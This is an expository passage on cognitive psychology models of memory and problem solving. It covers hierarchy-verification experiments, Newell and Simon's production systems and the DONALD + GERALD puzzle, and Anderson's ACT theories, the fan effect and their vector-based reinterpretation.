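Familiar words make it hard to test how people search a hierarchy, because researchers can't know which facts someone has already memorised. Murphy and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching university students new material in four experiments. The first used coloured shapes whose features formed a hidden hierarchy. For example, all dotted shapes were green, and all green shapes were large. The other three used a hierarchy of invented names, which students learned from drawings of bugs, a tree diagram, or separate sentences such as "All HOBNIKs are FACNERs".

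They then judged sentences whose terms were one, two or three links apart. The table gives average times in seconds for true sentences that began with one of the most specific classes. For the last three experiments, the times are from the students who learned those classes first.

| What the students learned | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coloured shapes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
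| Drawings of bugs | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| A tree diagram | 4.9 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Separate sentences | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |

Only students who had memorised separate sentences showed the pattern that Collins and Quillian had predicted. The small differences for coloured shapes were not statistically significant. With the bugs and the tree diagram, students responded fastest to sentences whose terms were three links apart, as did students who learned the most general classes first.

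Murphy and colleagues suggest that the students had found easier methods. The most general bug classes depended on a single feature, body shape, so students could check them quickly. Those who saw the diagram may have remembered which side of the tree each name was on. With the coloured shapes, students took longer when a sentence began with a larger class, as if they were recalling examples and checking each one.

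The students who learned separate sentences had no such shortcuts. Averaged over both learning orders, the second link added about 2 seconds to their answers and the third about 1.6 seconds, each more than twenty times the 1969 estimate of 75 milliseconds. People can evidently reason up a hierarchy, but slowly when the facts are new. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people do it mainly when they have no faster way to answer. The hierarchies were small and the students had only just learned them, so years of experience might change the times. Murphy and colleagues doubt that practice would produce the missing pattern, because people who know a subject well can retrieve more facts directly.

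### What the experiments say about relations

The experiments count against a strict hierarchy in which people store each property once and cross every link at the same speed. Human memory may benefit more from fast answers than from saving space, in which case it makes sense to store useful facts more than once.

These results do not show that long-term memory lacks labelled relations. Shoben and colleagues cite an observation by Hollan (1975) that any set of features can be redrawn as a network by linking each feature to a node for the whole set. They therefore thought the choice between networks and feature sets mattered less than which facts people store and which they infer. Even a network theory has to allow some inference, since hardly anyone has memorised that Julius Caesar was a living thing.

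The sentences in these experiments also required little binding. To decide whether a canary is a bird or has skin, a person needs only the concept and its classes or properties, which a list of features can supply. None of the tests required people to distinguish "the doctor hates the lawyer" from "the lawyer hates the doctor".

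## Newell and Simon's production systems

People in the sentence experiments answered each question within seconds, whereas Newell and Simon studied people who worked on a single problem for several minutes or longer. This kind of work depends heavily on short-term memory because the solver keeps forming temporary relations. In a puzzle that replaces digits with letters, for example, someone may suppose that L is 3, see what follows, and then drop the idea.

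### From one program to many rules

For a decade from 1957, Newell and Simon's theory centred on a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS). GPS compares the current state of a problem with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and applies an operation that can reduce it. In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article named after the book they were about to publish, Simon and Newell report that data from more tasks had shown this method to be a special case. People often use it to prove theorems, but in an arithmetic puzzle they mostly work out what the known digits imply.

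Simon and Newell also wanted a program that a person could plausibly acquire in small steps. Most large programs stop doing anything useful if a single subroutine fails, so it is hard to see how they could have grown gradually. In a production system, each rule is independent of the structure of the others, so a learner can add rules one at a time. A chess player who starts to notice passed pawns can add a rule about them and keep all the old rules. This independence is limited, because a new rule may apply in situations that an older rule used to handle.

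The 1971 article offers this only as a possible account of learning. Anderson (1993) built on the idea, explaining complex skills as sets of many such rules, each learned separately.

### The production cycle

Each rule in a production system, called a production, has a condition that tests the contents of working memory, such as whether it is Black's move in a chess game. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe an interpreter that runs in a loop:

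1. **Match.** It compares the rules' conditions with working memory.
2. **Choose.** If several rules match, it selects one. In the simplest systems the rules have a fixed order and the first match wins.
3. **Act.** It carries out the rule's action, which usually adds or changes symbols in working memory.
4. **Repeat.** It starts again with working memory as it now stands.

A production system chooses each step by matching its rules against the data in working memory, whereas an ordinary program keeps a record of which instruction comes next. Anything that should influence the next step, including the solver's goals, must therefore be in working memory. A new fact can redirect the program on the next cycle, but the interpreter has to spend time checking the rules again.

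Conditions can contain variables. A rule that begins "if letter *v* equals digit *d*" matches the stored structure "T = 0" by binding *v* to T and *d* to 0, and its action can then use T. The same rule works for every letter in a puzzle because the structure keeps the letter, the digit and the relation "equals" as separate symbols.

In programs that model people, working memory stands for short-term memory. It is a list of typically about seven elements, each of which can be a structure such as "T = 0". In Newell's system PSG, the list is ordered. New elements enter at the front, and when the list is full, elements drop off the far end and are forgotten. When a rule matches an element, that element moves back to the front, so elements in use tend to stay on the list.

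Simon and Newell took the figure of seven symbols for short-term memory from experiments on immediate recall. They estimated that moving a symbol into or out of short-term memory takes about 200 milliseconds, while storing one in long-term memory takes 5 to 10 seconds. In their theory, long-term memory has practically unlimited capacity and holds the general methods that people bring to a new task, but storing symbols there is too slow for a solver who needs to keep track of many passing ideas.

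### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

The best-known test of the theory used this sum, in which each of ten letters stands for a different digit:

| Column | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| | D | O | N | A | L | D |
| + | G | E | R | A | L | D |
| = | R | O | B | E | R | T |

The solver learns at the start that D is 5. That leaves 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. At five attempts a minute, trying them all would take about 50 days without a break, yet many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less.

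Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, give four simplified rules from a model of one solver, known as Subject 3. In words, they are:

- **Rule 1.** If a letter or carry has a known or assumed value, find a column that contains it and process that column.
- **Rule 2.** If the goal is to find a particular letter, find a column that contains it and process that column for the letter.
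- **Rule 9.** If the goal is to find a whole set of letters, pick one of them and make finding it a goal.
- **Rule 11.** If a letter turns out to equal a digit, test whether that digit is allowed.

The opening of the solution then runs as follows, with the newest elements on the left:

| Rule | What happens | Working memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | D = 5; goal: all letters |
| 1 | Finds D in column 1 and adds 5 + 5 | T = 0; carry into column 2 = 1; D = 5; goal: all letters |
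| 11 | Confirms that T can be 0 | No change |
| 1 | Looks for another T and finds none | No change |
| 9 | Picks R | Goal: R; T = 0; carry into column 2 = 1; D = 5; goal: all letters |
| 2 | Finds R in column 2, where L + L + 1 must be odd | R is odd; goal: R; T = 0; carry into column 2 = 1; D = 5; goal: all letters |

Rule 1 acts twice, first with its variable bound to D and then to T. "Goal: R" is an ordinary element, and rule 2 matches it just as rule 1 matches "T = 0". The four rules alone do not determine the order of the steps. For example, rule 1 could match "D = 5" again on every cycle, so the full model needs more rules or a way to choose between them.

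Even this short example would overflow a PSG memory with room for five elements. The last step would push out "D = 5", which no rule had matched since the first step. Subject 3 could have safely forgotten it, having written the digits on paper.

The remaining digits follow from the columns:

1. In column 5, O plus E gives O again, so E and the carry must add up to 0 or 10. T has already taken 0, so E is 9 and the carry is 1.
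2. In column 6, R is more than 5. It is also odd, and E has taken 9, so R is 7.
3. In column 3, A + A plus a carry ends in 9. The carry must be 1, and A is 4 because 9 is taken.
4. In column 2, L + L + 1 ends in 7 and produces that carry, so L is 8.
5. In column 6, 5 + G + 1 is 7, so G is 1.
6. In column 4, N + 7 must equal B + 10. Of the remaining digits 2, 3 and 6, only N = 6 and B = 3 fit, which leaves O = 2.

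The full sum is 526485 + 197485 = 723970. Simon and Newell found that everyone who solved the puzzle assigned the digits in roughly this order. They attribute this order to a rule of thumb, which is to work next on the column that the known digits constrain most. The rule almost eliminates trial and error and lets the solver write down each digit as soon as it is certain, which reduces the load on short-term memory. The shared order is good evidence that people work step by step and use such a rule. It is weaker evidence for production systems, because a conventional program that used the same rule would find the digits in the same order.

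### Thinking aloud

To see the steps between one digit and the next, Newell and Simon asked people to say aloud whatever came to mind as they worked, however fragmentary or trivial. The experimenter prompted anyone who fell silent. The researchers then divided each recording into short phrases, each about a single topic, with more than 280 for Subject 3. Subject 3 begins by saying that each D is 5 and "therefore, T is zero", then looks for another T and soon concludes that R must be odd.

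The researchers inferred from such a record what the person knew at each moment and which mental operation led from one state of knowledge to the next. *Protocol Analysis*, a textbook chapter on the method, explains that they look for similar operations and assume these are repeated uses of the same one. Four basic operations covered Subject 3's work on the puzzle itself: processing a column, assigning a value to a letter or carry, listing its possible values, and testing whether a digit is allowed.

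The researchers drew the result as a problem behaviour graph. Each node is a state of knowledge and each link is an operation. When a solver gives up on a line of thought, the graph returns to an earlier state and starts a new branch from there. Subject 3's graph does this almost at once. After concluding that R is odd, Subject 3 went over column 2 again to explain why. Two equal numbers add up to an even number, and the carry makes the sum odd.

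In a separate step, the researchers wrote a production system, a set of rules to choose the right operation at each node. They ran the rules by hand or on a computer and compared the resulting sequence with the graph. The model also needed operations for directing attention, such as finding a column, that people often don't mention. Waterman and Newell therefore did not count a step missing from the record as a failure unless it contradicted the record.

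### What a single record can support

Subject 3's record constrains a theory at hundreds of points, whereas psychology experiments often reduce a person's performance to one number per question. But the researchers had already studied this record when they wrote the rules to explain it, and Waterman and Newell treated predicting new behaviour as a separate task for the future.

Reproducing a high share of the steps correctly would not be enough to establish the model. As Waterman and Newell point out, one could write a separate rule for every node in the graph, and that system would reproduce the record perfectly without explaining it. A good model covers many nodes with far fewer rules, so the number of rules matters as much as the share of steps they cover. Even then, different sets of rules may fit about equally well. The record contains 70 cases of Subject 3 processing a column. Researchers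 had derived two different programs for that operation by hand, and neither fully fitted the data.

Other solvers provide some support. According to Waterman and Newell, almost every subject had a version of rule 1, which puts new information to use, and all had a rule for tracing a contradiction back to the assumption behind it. But researchers who expect such rules may find them more easily. Waterman and Newell hoped to reduce the role of judgement with PAS-I, a program that built the problem behaviour graph from the transcript. Researchers still had to supply the list of possible operations and the rules for interpreting the subject's language, and PAS-I did not derive the productions.

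Chess, a quite different task, offers a more independent test of the limit on short-term memory. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that players follow one line of moves to a position they can judge, return to the position on the board, and then try another line. The chess program MATER searched more efficiently by keeping a list of promising positions, and it could resume from any of them. Simon and Newell argue that people do not search this way because they would have to hold too many positions in short-term memory.

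Critics complained that Newell and Simon had tested the theory in detail on only three tasks, chess, logic proofs and letter puzzles, all highly structured. They also objected that the theory explains what people do only once the researcher has specified how they represent the problem. Simon and Newell accepted that this second point was a serious gap, and they showed how much the representation can matter with the example of a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players. Searching through possible pairings for the smallest number of matches is hopeless, but it is easy to see that 108 are needed, because each match eliminates one player and only the winner remains.

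Some critics went further and argued that the real problem solving is over once a person has found a representation. Simon and Newell replied that if this were true, a second puzzle of the same kind would be trivial, and it isn't. Their reply answers the stronger objection, but the theory still doesn't explain where the representation comes from.

Davis and King note that production systems can compute anything that other programming methods can. Writing rules that reproduce a behaviour therefore doesn't show that the mind uses such rules. A test needs more specific evidence, such as how long the steps take or what the system forgets. In their 1972 book, Newell and Simon wrote of a "strong premonition" that human thought is organised as a production system, but said they could not yet make a conclusive case for it.

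### Twenty questions

Newell was also dissatisfied with the rest of experimental psychology. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions that guided their experiments, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. The phenomena included Collins and Quillian's hierarchy in long-term memory and their principle of cognitive economy. Newell admired much of this work but doubted that it would ever add up to a theory of the mind, because the questions never seemed to get settled.

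In one example, people hear three items in the left ear and, at the same time, three others in the right. They find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them in pairs. Donald Broadbent had explained this 18 years earlier by the time it takes to switch attention between the ears, but hundreds of papers later researchers were still proposing new explanations.

Newell argued that people can do the same task in different ways, and that researchers often don't know which method a person is using. Averaging over methods makes this problem worse. David Klahr, for instance, measured how long people take to say how many dots they see. For small numbers, each extra dot seemed to add 66 milliseconds. When Klahr looked at one person and only at answers given without an eye movement, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. The later experiments on invented hierarchies had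 the same problem, because the students used different methods.

Newell thought psychologists could narrow down the possible methods only if they specified the mind's control structure, meaning whatever determines which operation comes next. Diagrams of processing stages usually left this out. Newell knew of just one model that included it, the production system, though he expected others to follow. He proposed three ways forward:

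- Build models complete enough to carry out the experimental task themselves.
- Direct many studies at one complex task, such as chess, so that their results have to fit together.
- Build a single program that can do many different experimental tasks.

A study by Donald Dansereau came close to the second proposal and avoided the weakness of fitting a model afterwards. Dansereau modeled how people multiply numbers such as 17 × 638 in their heads. The model needed several values, such as the time to move a number in and out of memory, which Dansereau measured in separate small experiments instead of adjusting them until the model matched the multiplication times.

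### PSG and short-term memory

In a companion paper, Newell applied PSG ("production system, version G") to short-term memory tasks. His main example was a task devised by Saul Sternberg, in which people memorise a few digits, see another digit, and say as quickly as possible whether it was among them. They take longer when there are more digits to remember, and the usual explanation was that they search through the digits one by one.

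Davis and King describe how Newell built up the model. His first, simple set of rules gave the right answers but did not reproduce the response times. He then added hypotheses about how the digits get into memory, which produced a good simulation with few rules. The work suggested a new explanation, that some of the timing effects could come from decoding what the person has memorised rather than searching through it.

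This is a better use of production systems than just writing rules that give the right answers. Different rule sets predict different speeds and errors, so researchers can compare them as rival theories. But Newell refined the rules after seeing the timing results, so the decoding explanation still needed new experiments. The choice of PSG was also unsettled. Newell compared finding the mind's control structure to working out a computer's machine language from only the output of its programs. Many control structures could produce the same results on one task, so researchers would need a large and varied set of tasks to distinguish them.

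Few psychologists were in a position to run such comparisons. *Report on a Workshop in New Techniques in Cognitive Research* (Newell, Simon and colleagues, 1972) describes a nine-day event at which 20 participants, with a staff of 21, tried out PSG and six other programs. The organisers held it because papers and lectures had failed to convey how such programs worked.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

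In their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon made a broader claim that does not depend on production systems. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine, biological or artificial, that contains symbols and processes for working with them. Symbols are physical patterns that can combine into larger structures. The processes create, change, copy and destroy these structures. Two further abilities are essential:

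- **Designation.** A structure can stand for something else, such as an object or another structure, so that the system can use it to affect that thing or respond to it.
- **Interpretation.** A structure can stand for a process, which the system can then carry out.

A production system running on a computer has both designation and interpretation. The expression "T = 0" designates a fact about the puzzle, and the interpreter can carry out the action stored in a rule. Quillian's network and the programs that search it also qualify as a physical symbol system, as does any general-purpose computer with enough memory.

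Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, meaning intelligence of about the same scope as a person's. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to be intelligent, though it may not be already. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

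Newell and Simon presented the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim, comparable to the theory that all living things consist of cells. Their evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence was the growing range of tasks that AI programs could do, although each program could do only a few of them. To argue that symbol systems are also necessary, they relied on models of human thinking, such as the model of Subject 3. These models show that symbols can account for some human behaviour, but not that nothing else could. Newell and Simon also cited the lack of any specific rival explanation of intelligence, an argument that would hold only until someone produced one.

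## Anderson's theories HAM and ACT

Newell and Simon gave a detailed account of short-term memory and the rules that use it, but said much less about how people organise long-term memory, which is where John Anderson started. In 1973 Anderson and Gordon Bower published HAM, short for "human associative memory", a theory in which people store facts as a network of propositions. *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) describes a proposition as more abstract than any sentence that expresses it, capable of being true or false, and governed by definite rules for how its parts fit together. "The lawyer is in the park" and its French translation could therefore share one proposition. Anderson and Bower thought that people remember scenes in the same format, as interpretations rather than raw pictures.

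HAM covered what people know but not what they can do, such as adding up a column of figures. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, describes how the theory grew to include skills:

| Theory | Year | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| HAM | 1973 | A network of propositions for facts |
| ACT | 1976 | Productions, borrowed from Newell, for skills |
| ACT* | 1983 | Assumptions about how neurons might run the system and how people acquire productions |
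| ACT-R | 1993 | Learning and retrieval tuned to how useful each piece of knowledge has been |

From 1976 on, the theory distinguished declarative knowledge (facts in the network) from procedural knowledge (productions). Both belong to long-term memory. Anderson, Kline and Beasley wrote that their ultimate goal was for ACT to learn procedures as complex as those of language and computer programming.

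### Working memory as the active part of the network

Working memory in ACT is the currently active part of the network, together with the current goal. A fact enters working memory when it becomes active and leaves when its activation fades, but it stays in the same place in the network. In Newell's PSG, working memory was a short list, separate from long-term memory.

Anderson (1981), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, illustrates this with twelve productions for column addition. Suppose the right-hand column contains the digits 4, 8 and 3. The first productions set up a stack of four goals: to do the problem, to work through its columns, to work through the rows of this column, and to add the top digit to a running total. Only the last goal is in force at this point. A production then applies that reads, slightly shortened:

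- **If** the goal is to add a digit to a number, the number is a single digit, and a stored fact gives the sum of the two,
- **then** make that sum the result and remove the goal.

The production contains the procedure, and the network supplies arithmetic facts such as 4 + 8 = 12. As the digits 4, 8 and 3 are added, the running total goes from 0 to 4, then to 12, then to 15. Another production then writes the 5, carries the 1 and returns control to the goal of working through the columns.

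When several productions match, ACT uses three principles to choose among them. A production can't apply twice to the same data in the same way, which prevents the endless repetition that was a risk with rule 1 in the model of Subject 3. A specific production takes precedence over a general one, so a rule that makes "men" the plural of "man" overrides the rule that adds "s". ACT also favours stronger productions, those it has applied successfully more often.

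### The fan effect

In Anderson's best-known experiment, from 1974, people studied 26 sentences like "a lawyer is in the park", which gave one to three facts about each person and each place. They practised with questions such as "Where are the lawyers?" and "Who is in the park?" until they could recall everything. They then saw one sentence at a time and pressed a key to say whether they had studied it. The sentences they had not studied recombined people and places from the list, so every word was familiar.

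The table gives the average response times in seconds:

| Facts about the place | True, 1 fact about the person | True, 2 facts | True, 3 facts | False, 1 fact about the person | False, 2 facts | False, 3 facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.111 | 1.174 | 1.222 | 1.197 | 1.221 | 1.264 |
| 2 | 1.167 | 1.198 | 1.222 | 1.250 | 1.356 | 1.291 |
| 3 | 1.153 | 1.233 | 1.357 | 1.262 | 1.471 | 1.465 |

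Individual cells are uneven, but people generally took longer to respond the more facts they had learned about either concept. This is the fan effect. For true sentences, going from one to three facts about the person added an average of 123 milliseconds, and going from one to three facts about the place added 79. False sentences took about 100 milliseconds longer than true ones.

Anderson explained the effect by divided activation. As in Collins and Loftus's theory, activation spreads from every concept in the sentence, but in Anderson's theory each concept has a limited amount to share among its links. If someone knows three facts about the lawyer, each link gets less activation than if they know only one, so they take longer to recognize the fact that the lawyer is in the park. Knowing more facts about the place also slowed people down, which counts against the idea that the search starts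 from the person alone.

The links don't have to share activation equally. In another experiment, people studied two facts about a lawyer equally often, and four facts about a farmer, one of them three times as often as each of the others. That fact therefore made up half of the practice on the farmer, as each lawyer fact did for the lawyer. People recognised that fact and the lawyer facts at about the same speed, although the farmer had twice as many links. Speed depended on a fact's share of the practice, which suggests that stronger links take more of the activation.

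Anderson and Paulson found the same pattern with drawings of faces, so the effect is not limited to words. People took longer to recognise a face when its hair, eyes, mouth or chin also appeared in other faces they had studied.

### Rejecting false sentences

Spreading activation cannot confirm a false sentence, because no stored fact matches it. Anderson proposed that people wait for activation from the sentence's concepts to meet, and answer "no" if it has not met after a certain time. They must wait longer for concepts with more stored facts, because a true sentence about those concepts would take longer to confirm. This accounts for the fan effect on false sentences.

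King and Anderson tested this explanation by having people memorise pairs of sentences. Some pairs shared a person, such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer". Others had nothing in common, such as "The fireman hated the mailman" and "The soldier bandaged the sailor". People then saw a verb and a noun and judged whether they came from the same sentence.

The shared doctor made no difference to correct combinations such as "touched debutante", but people were much slower to reject "touched lawyer" than "hated sailor" and made more errors. According to Anderson, activation from "touched" and "lawyer" meets through the doctor, and people either accept this false connection or take time to rule it out.

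People therefore can't determine from activation alone which facts they have learned. Activation shows that "touched" and "lawyer" are connected, but not that the connection runs through two separate propositions. The theory also needs a process that reads the relations. Lewis and Anderson (1976), in *Interference with Real World Knowledge*, include such a process, which checks whether the connection found in memory matches the sentence.

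### Invented facts about real people

Lewis and Anderson tested whether the fan effect also applies to facts people knew before the experiment. Their 26 participants read invented facts about well-known people, such as "Napoleon Bonaparte was from India", and wrote a short continuation of each. They learned zero to four invented facts about each person. In the test, they had to answer "true" to real facts as well as to the invented ones they had studied.

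The more invented facts people had learned about someone, the longer they took to confirm a real fact about that person. They still confirmed real facts faster than invented ones, which the theory predicts if years of exposure have strengthened the links to real facts. The results exclude three participants who made too many errors. The others reported that nearly all the names were familiar.

Lewis and Anderson recognised another possible explanation, that people store the two kinds of fact separately and lose time by searching the invented ones first. They therefore also tested real facts on their own in a second experiment. People answered more slowly when the test mixed the two kinds, so deciding where to search may account for part of the delay. The ACT model fitted the results better than a rival model did, although some of the values it required seemed unreasonable to Lewis and Anderson.

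### The ACT-R equations

In ACT-R, a fact's activation estimates the odds, on a logarithmic scale, that the person will need it now. The estimate combines how useful the fact has been in the past with how well it fits the current context. Lael Schooler's analysis of *New York Times* headlines shows why context is informative. The word "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing in a headline on a given day, but a 75% chance if "virus" also appeared that day.

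For a fact with activation *A*, the equations are:

*A* = *B* + Σ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼ

*S*ⱼ = *S* − ln(fanⱼ)

*T* = *I* + *F* × e^(−*A*)

*B* is the base-level activation, which reflects how often and how recently the person has used the fact. The sum covers each concept *j* in the sentence. *W*ⱼ is the attention the concept receives, and *S*ⱼ is the strength of its association with the fact. *S* is a constant, *T* is the response time, *F* scales the retrieval time, and *I* is the time taken by everything else, such as reading the sentence and pressing the key.

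The logarithm comes from probability. If four facts each place a different person in the park, each fact has a one-in-four chance of being the relevant one when the word "park" appears, and ln(1/4) = −ln 4.

Kelly, Kwok and West, in *Holographic Declarative Memory and the Fan Effect*, list the values that Anderson and Lynne Reder used in 1999: *S* = 1.45, *W* = 1/3, *I* = 845 milliseconds and *F* = 613 milliseconds. The model gives every fact the same base level, so *B* drops out. The remaining third of the attention goes to "in", which occurs in every sentence and can also be left out. The calculation then runs as follows:

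1. **One fact each about the person and the place.** Since ln 1 = 0, both associations are 1.45. Activation is 1/3 × 1.45 + 1/3 × 1.45 = 0.967, and the predicted time is 845 + 613 × e^(−0.967) = 1,078 milliseconds.
2. **Three facts each.** Both associations fall to 1.45 − ln 3 = 0.351. Activation is 0.234, and the predicted time is 845 + 613 × e^(−0.234) = 1,330 milliseconds.

The measured times were 1,111 and 1,357 milliseconds. The difference of 246 milliseconds is very close to the 252 the model predicts. Kelly and colleagues give a slightly different constant in their simplified formula, which raises the two predicted times by 6 and 12 milliseconds.

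Across all the true sentences, the model's predictions correlate with the measured times at 0.95. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the modellers chose the values of *S*, *I* and *F* to fit the data. The equations predict times for true sentences better than for false ones. According to Kelly and colleagues, Anderson and Reder's model of false sentences fails on a variant of the task.

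### The paradox of the expert

Anderson found evidence that knowing more about a subject does not slow people's answers to questions about it. This conflicts with the idea that each new fact slows down the retrieval of the others, which implies that experts should be the slowest to answer questions about their own subject. In 1975, people took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for Birch Bayh, a less famous senator about whom they presumably knew less. These sentences lacked proper controls, but later experiments with better controls gave the same result.

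One reply is that experts have had far more practice. Anderson had people practise recognising sentences such as "The doctor hates the lawyer" five days a week for five weeks, until they had seen each one 600 times. Response times fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and the fan effect shrank. The fitted curves for sentences with and without fan both approach 0.36 seconds, so the effect would disappear with enough practice. This could explain why knowing many facts about Kennedy does little to slow people's responses, but it would explain why they respond faster about Kennedy than about Bayh only if they have also practised the facts about Kennedy more.

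Another reply is that people often judge whether a statement fits what they know, without retrieving the exact fact. In an experiment by Smith, Adams and Schorr, people learned that Marty "produced the sour note" and "realized his seam was split". An unrelated third fact, that Marty painted a barn, slowed them down, but one that tied the story together, that he played damaged bagpipes, did not.

Reder and Anderson showed that the fan effect, in which extra facts slow recognition, depends on the false sentences in the test. People learned several facts about a doctor taking a train. If the false sentences were about something else, such as washing clothes, extra facts about the journey did not slow people down. If the false sentences were also about trains, people had to remember exactly what they had read, and a large fan effect returned. When Reder and Ross asked people only whether a statement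 was consistent with what they had studied, more facts made them faster.

These experiments explain how experts can be fast while keeping the assumption that activation is divided. They also limit what researchers can predict from the fan effect, since they have to know which kind of judgement people are making. Newell had warned psychologists about this problem in 1972.

Fisher, Fegley and colleagues pointed out in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R* (2022) that laboratory experiments usually test at most about four facts per concept, whereas people know far more about many things in their lives. They simulated larger numbers of facts. The standard teaching version of the model answered perfectly with up to three facts per concept, but beyond that its accuracy fell at once to 50%, the result of guessing. Adding random variation in activation made the decline gradual and kept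 response times between about 0.9 and 1.6 seconds. With some settings, however, accuracy on true sentences fell almost to zero before rising back to 50%.

Such predictions are hard to test because the number of sentences grows with the square of the fan. With 25 facts per concept, the simplest design needs 1,250 sentences. At two seconds per sentence, going through the list once takes about 40 minutes. With 100 facts per concept, it takes 11 hours.

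### Mental models

In 1991, Radvansky and Zacks proposed instead that people combine related facts into mental models of situations, and that the fan effect comes from having to search several models. Someone who learns that a potted plant, a pay phone and a mirror are in the hotel can form a single model of the hotel, but someone who learns that the plant is in three buildings needs three models. Extra facts about the object should therefore slow people down more than extra facts about the place, and Radvansky and Zacks found that they did.

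ACT-R can fit this result by assuming that people paid more attention to the objects, which increases their *W* and therefore their fan effect. That explanation is convincing only if researchers can control or measure attention separately. In 2004, Anderson's laboratory controlled it while teaching two groups sentences about people in places. One group saw photographs of the people and answered practice questions only about them, while the other saw the places laid out on a grid and answered questions only about the places. The researchers also told the first group to organise the facts by person and the second to organise them by place.

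Extra facts about the emphasised concept had a larger effect than extra facts about the other concept, the opposite of what should have happened if people formed models around the emphasised one. In the group that focused on people, each extra fact about a person added 98 milliseconds and each extra fact about a place added 63. In the group that focused on places, the figures were 118 for places and 73 for people.

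This supports ACT-R's account of attention, but it doesn't fully answer Radvansky and Zacks. Their participants organised the facts by what made sense, since a hotel can hold many objects while a plant can be in only one place at a time. Instructions and practice questions may not lead people to organise facts in the same way.

### Can behaviour reveal the form of memory?

Both sides in that dispute assumed that response times could show how people represent facts. In 1978, Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not establish this. He made the argument in a debate over whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as propositions.

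Anderson held, as Zenon Pylyshyn had, that a representation cannot be used to make predictions until a theory specifies the processes that use it. To show how much the choice of processes matters, Anderson defended a deliberately crude picture theory. It stored a chess position as several overlapping grids of coloured dots. Directed associations joined the grids to each other and to strings of words such as "knight attacks king". The theory contained no propositions, yet it could meet the usual objections to pictures. For example, critics had said that people can retrieve a meaningful part of an image directly from a description, which an uninterpreted picture would not allow. In Anderson's theory, people could retrieve that part through the words attached to it.

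In general, one theory can imitate another if their representations correspond one to one. Suppose each triple such as (lawyer, in, park) corresponds to exactly one pattern of active units. A process that works on the patterns can then match any process that works on the triples. It translates the patterns into triples, performs the same operation and translates the result back. The two processes will give identical answers, and if the theorist is also free to choose how long each step takes, their response times can be identical too.

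Anderson concluded that without decisive physiological evidence, researchers could not determine whether a representation consists of pictures or propositions. They might still prefer one theory because it is simpler or more efficient, and comparing theories this way might show whether people use one code or two.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion. Hayes-Roth rejected, among other things, the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. This matters because translation in both directions fails if one format loses details that the other keeps. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional theory deserves equal credit merely because it can be made to fit data that support images. A theory that predicted the data in advance deserves more credit than one adjusted afterwards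 to imitate it. Anderson's argument therefore makes it risky to infer a format from a single effect, but doesn't show that every format explains a large body of evidence equally well.

### The fan effect without symbols

In 2015, Kelly and colleagues gave an example, Holographic Declarative Memory, which replaces ACT-R's store of facts. It represents each concept with vectors (long rows of numbers) instead of a symbol. One vector, which starts out random, identifies the concept, and another accumulates what the model learns about it.

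If the model learns that the hippy is in the park, it adds a vector for the question "who is in the park?" to the memory vector for "hippy". A fixed reordering of the numbers keeps track of which word came first. To recognise the sentence later, the model measures the cosine of the angle between the question vector and the memory vector. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

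With one fact about the hippy, the memory vector and the question vector are identical, and their cosine is 1. With two facts, the memory vector lies halfway between the two question vectors, and its cosine with each is 0.71. With three, it is 0.58. In general, the cosine is about 1 divided by the square root of the fan. Facts compete because they share one vector, so the modellers don't have to set the strength of each association by hand.

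Kelly and colleagues used the average of the cosines for the person and the place as activation and kept Anderson and Reder's other values. The predicted times for true sentences correlated with the human data at 0.91. But correlation measures only whether the times rise together, not whether they rise by the same amount. With the cosines above, the timing equation gives 1,071 milliseconds for one fact each and 1,189 for three facts each. This difference of 118 milliseconds is less than half the 246 in the human data. A larger *F* would correct this, but the model would then no longer keep all of Anderson and Reder's other values.

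The vector model also makes a different prediction when people have studied some facts more often than others. It exaggerates the advantage of the most frequent fact, which Kelly and colleagues say may be wrong. In Anderson's experiment with the lawyer and the farmer, the cosine would be 0.87 for the farmer's frequent fact and 0.71 for each lawyer fact. People should therefore retrieve the farmer fact slightly faster, by about 20 milliseconds if they know only one fact about each place. Anderson found little or no difference, but only a very precise experiment could rule out one this small.

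The fan effect is therefore good evidence that facts about the same concept compete during retrieval, but weak evidence that memory consists of separate nodes and links. The vector model still has to record which person is in which place. It stores this relation in a distributed form, and it exchanges information with the rest of ACT-R in symbols.

### Learning skills, and teaching them

Anderson also used the combination of facts and productions to explain how people acquire skills. In ACT, learners first store instructions as facts and apply them with general methods, often rehearsing them in words. With practice, a process called knowledge compilation merges sequences of productions into single ones and builds the relevant facts into them. A geometry student who at first has to recall the rule about triangles with three matching sides later applies it without retrieving it from the network.

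ACT-R puts more weight on examples. A student who sees that 3*x* + 7 = 13 becomes 3*x* = 6 looks for a fact that connects the numbers, finds 7 + 6 = 13, and forms a production that can solve similar equations.

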